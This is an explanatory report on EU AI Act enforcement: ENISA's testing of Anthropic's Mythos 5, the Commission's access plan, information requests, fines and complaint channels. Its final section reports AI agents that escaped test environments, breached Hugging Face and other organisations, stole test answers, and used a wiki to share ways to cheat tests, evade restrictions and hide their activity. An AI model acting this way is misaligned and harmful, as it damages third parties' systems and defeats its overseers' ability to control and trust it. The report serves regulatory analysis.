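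ENISA did not get access to the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) both report that the Commission's spokesperson told journalists this, although The Next Web said it was unclear which version the agency received. ENISA may use the model only for defence. The public still doesn't know what the two sides agreed about how much Anthropic can see of EU systems, and the company declined to comment.

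On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. It said existing Glasswing members would move to the "Specialized Access" level. If that includes ENISA, the agency should now have the newer model, but neither side has confirmed this.

By the time ENISA started testing Mythos 5, it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The Next Web contrasts that week with the five months for Mythos. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI gave up little by letting ENISA test a commercial release, whereas Anthropic had never put Mythos on general sale. OpenAI also did not have to negotiate access during an export ban. Even so, OpenAI had been offering the EU access to its cyber models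 since May, and Anthropic could have started serious talks in April.

The reason for the agreement is unclear. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new powers made a difference. Anthropic made its offer two months before those powers began, but everyone involved knew the start date. The wait after June may have had more to do with the US government, or with the details of secure access.

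### Whether the AI Act reached Mythos

In the spring the AI Office could not yet force Anthropic to do anything, but the Act's duties already applied to new models, so it still matters whether they covered Mythos. No court or regulator has ruled on that question, and the answer probably changed between April and June.

CMS sees little doubt that Mythos belongs in the systemic-risk class, partly because the Act's recitals mention offensive cyber capabilities. But in April Anthropic had offered the model mainly to American organisations, so it may not have placed Mythos on the EU market.

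CMS also considers a rule that applies the Act when a company outside the EU runs an AI system and somebody uses its output in the EU. For example, if a Glasswing partner in California used Mythos to search software running on servers in Frankfurt, the list of flaws would be an output, and the partner might well use it in Germany. But CMS says it is unclear whether this would be enough for the Act to cover a model that nobody in the EU can use. In addition, the rule refers to AI systems, whereas the duties at issue here concern models.

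Anthropic could also point to the Act's research exemption, which CMS thinks it could probably rely on. The argument looks weak for Project Glasswing because the partners were searching software on which millions of people depend, and Anthropic had already set prices for use beyond the free credits, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That resembles a small commercial launch more than a laboratory trial. However, a launch confined to customers outside the EU would not be a launch in the EU, so in April Anthropic could probably argue that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

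By June that argument had become much weaker. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so a single new Glasswing partner using the model in the EU might have been enough for the Act to apply. (Anthropic did not name the 15 countries when it announced the expansion.) On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, the Act's duties arguably covered both. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5, the version with lighter safeguards, was a separate product it had never sold in Europe. But an authority assessing Fable 5 needs to know what the model can do if its safeguards fail, and testing Mythos 5 is the obvious way to find out. The testing rules in the Code of Practice rest on the same reasoning.

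After 2 August, the AI Office had a good case for demanding access under Article 92, the Act's provision on compulsory evaluations. It does not seem to have needed that power, because Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement.

ENISA got access for the September tests by joining Anthropic's programme for defenders, on terms that Anthropic had to accept. The Next Web gives the AI Act too much credit when it presents the tests as one of the first clear examples of the Act working as intended and traces the right of access to Article 55. That article lists what companies must do, and ENISA does not enforce the Act. ENISA's findings may be useful to the AI Office, but the tests do not establish whether Anthropic complied with the law, and it is unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

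### Anthropic's caution and Europe's dependence

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it kept Mythos from the public because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse without blocking legitimate security work. It was also worried about the pace of repairs, because the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them took longer than finding them. A quick public release would have let attackers search for the same flaws while many were still unfixed.

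None of this explains why a bank could have access to the model and an EU agency could not. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and wanted to limit leaks and "bureaucratic drag". He called the AI Office an "unknown quantity", unlike its British counterpart, which had a proven record. That may well have been Anthropic's reasoning, and the worry was reasonable because the office had few staff. But an authority can hardly build a record of testing frontier models if developers won't give it access to them.

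The White House also had a say in the decision. Schaefer reported in May that it opposed any wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Paul Timmers, a former Commission official who teaches at KU Leuven, said that selective distribution creates a bottleneck. He was particularly worried about banks, which depend on one another and often run old software. Large American banks could already use Mythos to look for weak points in their own systems, but European ones could not.

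In May this was partly a complaint about being left out. The June order made it much stronger by showing that access could also disappear overnight. European customers who had paid for Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks because of an American dispute they had no part in. American customers lost it too, but their government could decide when they would get it back. Mayer Brown notes that another developer, which it doesn't name, released its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the US government's request, so the order was not a matter of one company's bad relations with Washington.

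Europeans disagree about the remedy. Agence Europe reports that Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost". Others called for European models, though Schaefer notes that Mistral and the other European developers are well behind the Americans. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative quoted by Euronews (2026), thought the dependence lay less in the models than in the infrastructure they run on. She has a point, since a European model running on an American cloud would be exposed to a similar order.

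Europe may depend less on Anthropic over time, though perhaps no less on the United States. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Leila Chaibi, a French member of the Left group, feared that open models with such abilities, including Chinese ones, would appear in about the same period. Anybody could use these models, which would make them dangerous but would also prevent any government from taking them away from European defenders.

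### The Commission's plan for structured access

On 7 July, a week after Washington lifted its controls, the European Commission responded with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the most advanced models. The Commission accepted that restricted releases may be justified on safety grounds, but objected that developers rarely explain how they choose the organisations they admit. Anthropic had made much the same complaint about Washington in June, when it asked for a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

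The main proposal is a European "blueprint" for structured access, meaning access in stages for vetted users. The Commission is to write it with ENISA by the end of 2026. It should cover:

- which kinds of organisation may qualify, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers, and how to identify them;
- what security an organisation needs before it gets a model;
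- a common procedure for applications, with early notice from developers that plan a restricted release;
- what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

With such a document in place, ENISA and Anthropic might have spent less time on the security conditions. Sioli told the Parliament's committee in July that the document would also matter for relations with developers over the choice of trusted users. But it will be guidance, and the Commission said it would create no new obligations for developers. The Record notes that the action plan as a whole has no legal force. A developer can therefore agree that a European power company meets the criteria and still refuse it access.

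The last item on the list responds most directly to the June order, and it is also where the blueprint can help least. The EU can prepare for a sudden loss of access, for instance by arranging a substitute model in advance, but it cannot keep an American model running after the US government orders it shut off. The Commission also wants to explore joint purchasing with member states, which might get Europeans better terms but would leave them buying from the same few companies. In the longer term, it wants large-scale investment in European frontier models, which will take years.

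Two further measures concern testing. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to build a secure platform by the end of 2026 where authorities and infrastructure operators can learn to use AI in defence by trying it on simulated networks. Participants will have to arrange and pay for their own access to a model, so the platform will be of little use to anyone a developer has turned away. The Commission also plans to start a European centre in 2027 that would evaluate models for systemic risks and support the AI Office. It admits that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

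By early December 2026, less than four weeks before its own deadline, the European Commission did not appear to have published the blueprint. The Commission still describes it on its website as something it will develop.

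## The first information requests under the AI Act

ENISA could test Mythos because Anthropic agreed to it. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had powers that do not depend on a developer's consent. It first used them on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. A request is the mildest of the Office's legal tools, but it can start a procedure that ends with a large fine or with a model leaving the European market. By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any recipient.

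### What the Commission asked

Most of what the public knows about the questions comes from Henna Virkkunen, who gave an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She described two sets. The safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models and covered four subjects:

- how they secure their models and the buildings and machines that hold them, mainly so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
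- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

All four appear in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, but Article 55 of the Act explicitly mentions only the first. A company that refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, might question how outside evaluators relate to its legal duties. The Office could reply that it can't judge a company's risk assessment without knowing who checked it.

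The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its earlier, informal questions about copyright. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had described the leading developers' disclosures as vague, months before the Commission could compel developers to improve them.

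Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the document, titled "Simple request for information", was less simple than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In his reading, the Office now expects providers to have worked out which category their models belong to, written the documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in some other way. That last expectation goes slightly beyond the law, since non-signatories must comply with the Act, not the Code.

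### Who received the requests, and when

The Commission has not named the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman who said they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code by September, so at least nine recipients had not.

Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, says that the safety requests "reportedly" went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is doubtful. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months, and the developers whose models had caused security incidents in July are obvious candidates. The Commission confirmed that it was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not say whether either was on the list, according to *More than 30 AI companies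 were covered*. (It questioned both about their incidents in October.)

Press reports give several dates for the requests, which turn out to be dates of different events:

- On Monday 24 August the AI Office sent the requests. Both Mätzler and Wright give this date.
- On Wednesday 26 August Euractiv published Virkkunen's interview, in which she said the Commission had used its powers "this week", and a spokesman confirmed the number of companies.
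- On the weekend of 29 and 30 August Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.
- On Tuesday 1 September the Commission confirmed them again, and the news agency AFP reported this as the announcement, in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Under the Commission's procedural rules, the time to reply starts on the next working day after a company receives a request. If the companies received the requests on 24 August, their time would have started on 25 August. The Commission has not said how long they had.

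### What a company risks by not answering, or by answering badly

According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second, and the company faces a fine if it ignores that one too. Similarly, under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but not one that the Commission makes by formal decision. The AI Act is stricter, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not require a second request first. Sending one therefore looks more like the Commission's choice than the companies' right.

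The Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the provider did so through negligence and has followed every other rule. For example, if a company tells the AI Office that outsiders tested a model without its safeguards, but they tested the ordinary product, the Commission could fine the company for the false statement alone.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, a single ceiling of 3% of turnover covers both such failures in answering the Commission about general-purpose models and other breaches. Christoph mistakenly puts the ceiling for these failures at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The error is understandable because that lower tier exists, but Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows that it covers false information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the private firms that certify high-risk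 systems.

### Testing the model itself

If a company's answers do not settle whether it complies, *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, without having to show that the company's answers were inadequate.

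The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. The Commission must specify in a formal decision what access it wants, how and by when, and the access has to suit the purpose of the test. It can set a minimum speed, so a company cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to use. Depending on the purpose, the Commission can ask for:

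- a programming interface, through which testers send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer would;
- the source code and the machines that run the model, which can show how filters and monitoring work around it;
- the weights, with which testers can run the model themselves and retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while it is answering;
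- any access that the company gives its own employees.

These levels of access matter because testers using the ordinary interface can't tell whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is unable to help or was blocked by a filter. ENISA cannot demand any of this access.

The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. A developer that could read the test questions might work out what the Office suspected, or adjust the model to pass. But companies use logs to detect theft or misuse of their models. An official who could access a frontier model's weights without being logged would be a tempting target for a foreign intelligence service. The regulation limits this risk somewhat by allowing the order only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

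The Office can appoint independent experts to help with the testing, directly from the Scientific Panel or through an open call. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and it also looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably unavoidable, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked for the developers. The company under evaluation may object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection plainly proves that the expert is unsuitable.

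### Dialogue, corrective measures and emergency orders

Before demanding access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. It may hold another before requiring changes under Article 93. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph compares this with the settlement of competition cases, in which a company changes its conduct and the Commission never decides whether the original conduct was legal. Settling spares both sides years of litigation.

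If dialogue fails or the Office skips it, the Office can require the company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers of this power after new reports about OpenAI's agents. Drawing on AFP, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. Regnier said recalls were reserved for "extreme cases", and no order followed.

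The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster by imposing interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Before it can impose such measures, the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must point at first sight (prima facie) to an infringement.

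The Commission's power to order a company to withhold a product might not survive a court challenge. Article 101 lets the Commission write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and such an order is not obviously either of those. A company that received one could argue that only Parliament and the Council could create this power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only specifies when it can do so. No court has considered the question.

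### How a case for a fine proceeds

The Commission can ask questions, test a model and require measures without opening proceedings. Opening proceedings means it is considering a fine. If it finds no grounds for one, it must close the case by a decision. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or is found to have given misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly.

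If the Commission does find grounds, it sends the company preliminary findings, a written account of what it believes the company did wrong. The company gets at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for longer if it gives reasons before the deadline. The reply can run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes containing evidence do not count towards this limit. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a frontier model behaves, particularly if the company wants to repeat the Commission's tests. The page limit is less of a problem, since more than 50 pages of argument seldom improves a defence.

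The company can see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names in advance may read the full file, and they may not tell the company what the blacked-out passages contain. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. These limits protect rivals and customers who gave evidence, but they make the company's defence harder because its own engineers are the people most likely to spot a technical error in that evidence.

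The Commission then decides whether to impose a fine. A company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, meaning it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. If a company stops breaking a rule on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. A request about the matter on 1 March 2030 would move the deadline to 1 March 2035, and further steps could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest. The period is paused while a Commission decision is before the Court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also be extended.

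### What the fine could amount to

The 3% ceiling applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million. For a firm with €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the fixed ceiling of €15 million applies instead, which is 7.5% of its turnover.

The turnover is that of the "preceding financial year", which matters more than usual for AI companies because they grow so fast. Wright reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current income projected over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Three per cent of those figures is $270 million and $1.95 billion. If the Commission counts back from the date of its decision, as it does in competition cases, the ceiling for a fine in 2026 would have been less than $270 million, because Anthropic's actual revenue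 over the whole of 2025 must have been below its year-end rate. A decision in 2028 about the same conduct could have a ceiling many times higher, so a company growing this fast would not benefit from slow proceedings as companies normally do.

Within the ceiling, the Commission must set a proportionate fine and take into account any binding commitments and any promises made under the Code of Practice. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but sets no rate for them. A company that refuses access to a model may therefore face one large fine but little extra pressure for each further day it refuses.

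### How outsiders can bring a case to the Office

The AI Office does not have to find every breach itself. It has opened three channels for outsiders, which PPC Land describes in detail:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
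| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |

The general complaint tool excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain nearly all the Act's obligations for model providers. A novelist who suspects that a developer ignored her opt-out can't use the tool to complain about the developer's copyright policy. PPC Land expects publishers to be most interested in the copyright rules, but a publisher can use the complaint channel for downstream providers only if it also builds an AI system on the model.

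Companies that can use the complaints channel may hesitate to do so. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the right to complain belongs to firms that have built a system on the model, so a complainant is accusing its own supplier. The complaint must include the firm's name, and the supplier may read it later when given access to the file. However, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing proceedings that began with its complaint.

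The whistleblower tool may be more useful for the most serious matters. Employees know about failed tests and ignored warnings that no customer would see. They can also answer the AI Office's follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. The Commission has not said how many reports it has received.

### How many people do this work

The published staff figures count different groups, except for the safety unit totals, which differ slightly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most precise figures, which come from a Commission official.

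| Figure | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | The whole AI Office, in six teams, in July | Soares |
| Over 40 | The safety unit in June | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates frontier models, in July | The Next Web |
| 38 | The safety team in July | Soares |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team in July | Soares |
| 38 | Additional posts the Commission has proposed | Soares |

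The number of safety staff and the number of proposed posts are both 38, apparently by coincidence, and are easy to confuse. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, writes as if the 38 additional people were already joining the Office. According to Soares, the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Her version is more likely because it fits Politis's separate estimate of about 40 more posts in 2027.

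About 72 people work on the compliance and safety teams, and the August requests alone involve more than 30 companies. If all 38 new posts went to those two teams, they would have 110 people, well short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommends by 2030. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom the European Commission appointed as Lead Scientific Adviser. They can help judge difficult evaluations, but staff have to read the thousands of pages of replies.

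### Whether to press hard early

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". She argued that because the Office had so few staff, it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She said it could start with cyber risks, but should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible incident had occurred.

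The history of the DSA gives her some support. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened cases against X and other platforms within months of getting its powers. It fined none of them in the first year, but the platforms began to take compliance more seriously. He suggested in May that, instead of waiting for something to go wrong, the AI Office could likewise start by sending requests to every signatory of the Code, which would make such questions routine.

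The Commission acted early but did not follow either suggestion closely. It sent its copyright questions widely, to companies that had failed to publish a summary or answer informally, and its safety questions to only some of the leading developers. A Commission official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. One reasonable argument for this approach is that a cooperative company can explain a new testing method to officials in an afternoon, whereas a formal request sends the matter to its lawyers, and a small office lacks the resources to fight over information it could get by asking. The copyright requests need not have taken much time from safety work either, since checking whether a company has published a summary does not require a safety expert.

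But not sending formal requests to companies the Commission already talks to has a drawback. Article 101 penalises misleading information in the same clause as failure to answer a formal request, so it probably does not cover what a company says in informal talks. If the companies in the closest dialogue also have the most capable models, the Office may have less reliable promises from them than from less important developers. It could continue the talks and still formally request that these companies confirm their important answers, which would take little effort on either side.

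By November campaigners were calling on EU leaders to follow up the information requests with the Act's other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. The letter also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations, for example on how much computation a company used or how a model performed in tests. The request for more checking is the stronger of the two, because the Office can hardly justify a fine or a withdrawal with only the company's own account of the model. Article 92 gives the Commission the legal power to check, but by early December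 it had not announced any compulsory evaluations.

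## AI agents that left their test environments: OpenAI and Anthropic

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the closed environments in which the companies were testing them. (An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a long task by itself.) Some of the agents broke into other organisations' computers. These are the cases closest to formal proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission has questioned both companies, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

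### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the most serious case on 21 July. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. The Next Web reported that two models took part, including Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

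OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours. They also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, such as login credentials, and gained administrator rights over part of its cloud systems.

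OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which unintentionally taught them some of this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other outside systems.

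In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an earlier analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters gave a different account, based on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees on 5 August. He wrote that the monitoring system had missed the agents' behaviour, which came to light only when unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. If the later report is right, the monitoring system raised at least one alert and people misjudged it. That would be worse for OpenAI, because it could hardly call the result unforeseeable after a warning.

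### Three intrusions by Claude

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

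bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that had left the models connected to the open internet. The models treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, so Anthropic's mistake was simpler and probably easier to prevent.

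The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest intrusion happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day, and told the organisations on 27 July. Two had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

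### The takeover of a German-language wiki

OpenAI did not itself disclose that its agents had turned DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers, into a message board. Seetharaman and Satter revealed this on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents exchanged ways to cheat on tests, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. The researchers who found the activity counted more than 15,000 edits, while AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* reports about 18,000 messages.

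Willison, a programmer who turned the edits into a searchable database, dates the first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and began deleting what looked like spam. Two weeks later, activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, discovered the activity in late August. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had already known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, in which a model fails to follow human intentions. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

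The direct harm was slight. The moderator had to clean up, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything. But the agents tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considers this a hacking attempt, a description OpenAI disputes.

There may be many more such cases. Cornelißen notes that on 11 September researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. By then, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of that evidence is unconfirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the newly found sites to any company.

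### What the Commission did

Both companies told the Commission about the hacking incidents before they told the public. On 31 July, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It could not yet do so, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

On 7 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. "We have seen many losses of control recently," he told reporters. Four days later he warned of possible recalls and said the AI Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper".

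OpenAI gave the Commission a report on the wiki, which is more than American lawmakers got. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. A legal duty to report probably helped the Commission get this information. But OpenAI may have sent the report only after reporters had the story, in which case the EU learned little beyond what was in the news.

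The Commission also had reason to doubt what the companies chose to share. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, to examine the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI set the terms, which gave them only a few days in its offices and access to roughly one week of events. They could not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. He was criticizing the arrangement rather than the researchers, and his criticism applies equally to documents that a company voluntarily gives a regulator.

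On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged them insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin that day that the Office had sent requests, but she named no companies. A few days earlier, she had told the Scientific Panel that the questions to leading developers included whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

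The Commission has since confirmed that it sent requests to both companies and received replies. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU, according to people quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The location matters because Article 55 of the AI Act concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and Hugging Face is an American company. The wiki is the clearest European case so far. Most reports call it German, while Cornelißen places it in Graz, Austria, which is also in the EU.

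### When OpenAI had to report the wiki

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The deadlines of two and 15 days that Nolan attributes to Article 55 come from the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

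The public knows neither when OpenAI learned about the wiki nor when it filed the report. But the Commission had the report by 7 September, so it is possible to work backwards from the latest date on which OpenAI could have sent it:

| How the AI Office might classify the case | Deadline in the Code | If OpenAI reported on 7 September, it was on time only if it learned of the case on or after |
|---|---|---|
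| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 September |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 23 August |
| Misconduct without measurable damage | None stated | No date to calculate |

Reuters' sources said on 4 September that OpenAI had known for weeks. If that means at least two weeks, OpenAI knew by 21 August. It would then have had to report in August to meet the five-day deadline, and by 5 September to meet the 15-day deadline. Regnier refused to give the date of the report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met either deadline.

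It is also doubtful that either deadline applied. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki do not obviously qualify. If Olejnik is right about the hacking attempt, the AI Office could try to classify the case as a cybersecurity breach, but it would still have to show that the breach was serious. The Next Web concludes that unintended behaviour with no concrete damage has no obvious reporting deadline, and the Act's text supports that reading.

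Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty OpenAI was fulfilling when it filed its report. The company may have filed out of caution, or to show good faith to a regulator with new powers. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Regnier said, adding that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take.

Under the Code's deadlines, the duty to report becomes clear only after somebody has suffered serious harm, which is a weakness in this case. The wiki activity peaked in June, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denies that the two were connected, but in both cases agents used a shared message board to cheat on tests and evade controls. A regulator who heard about the wiki in June could have asked what else the agents could reach.

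Anthropic had identified all three of its intrusions by 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 29 July, the day before it announced them publicly. It briefed the Commission before the announcement, so it may well have met the deadline if an informal briefing counts as a report. But the first intrusion had happened in April. Because the five days begin only when the company knows of an incident, a developer that does not check its test records can go for months without a deadline. Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, which gives the AI Office some basis for asking why a developer had not checked its records.

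Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during pre-release testing, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, but it does not settle which events companies should report. OpenAI has promised its own framework for disclosing misalignment, but Nolan cites researchers who doubt that a voluntary framework will be enough.

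### Why the Act may not cover the tests

Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that lawyers were already asking in April 2025 how far the Act applies while a company is developing a model. There is an argument that it does not cover this stage.

1. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.
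2. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
3. Article 55 imposes its duties on providers, and a provider is a company that places a model on the market. A laboratory that has released nothing therefore has no duty to report.

Küsters makes this argument about the Hugging Face case, where the evaluation was internal and, in his account, the model was unreleased. The lawyers Constantin cites also think the exemption covers testing. OpenAI has said that the main model behind the breach was an internal research model that it never released, which supports this view.

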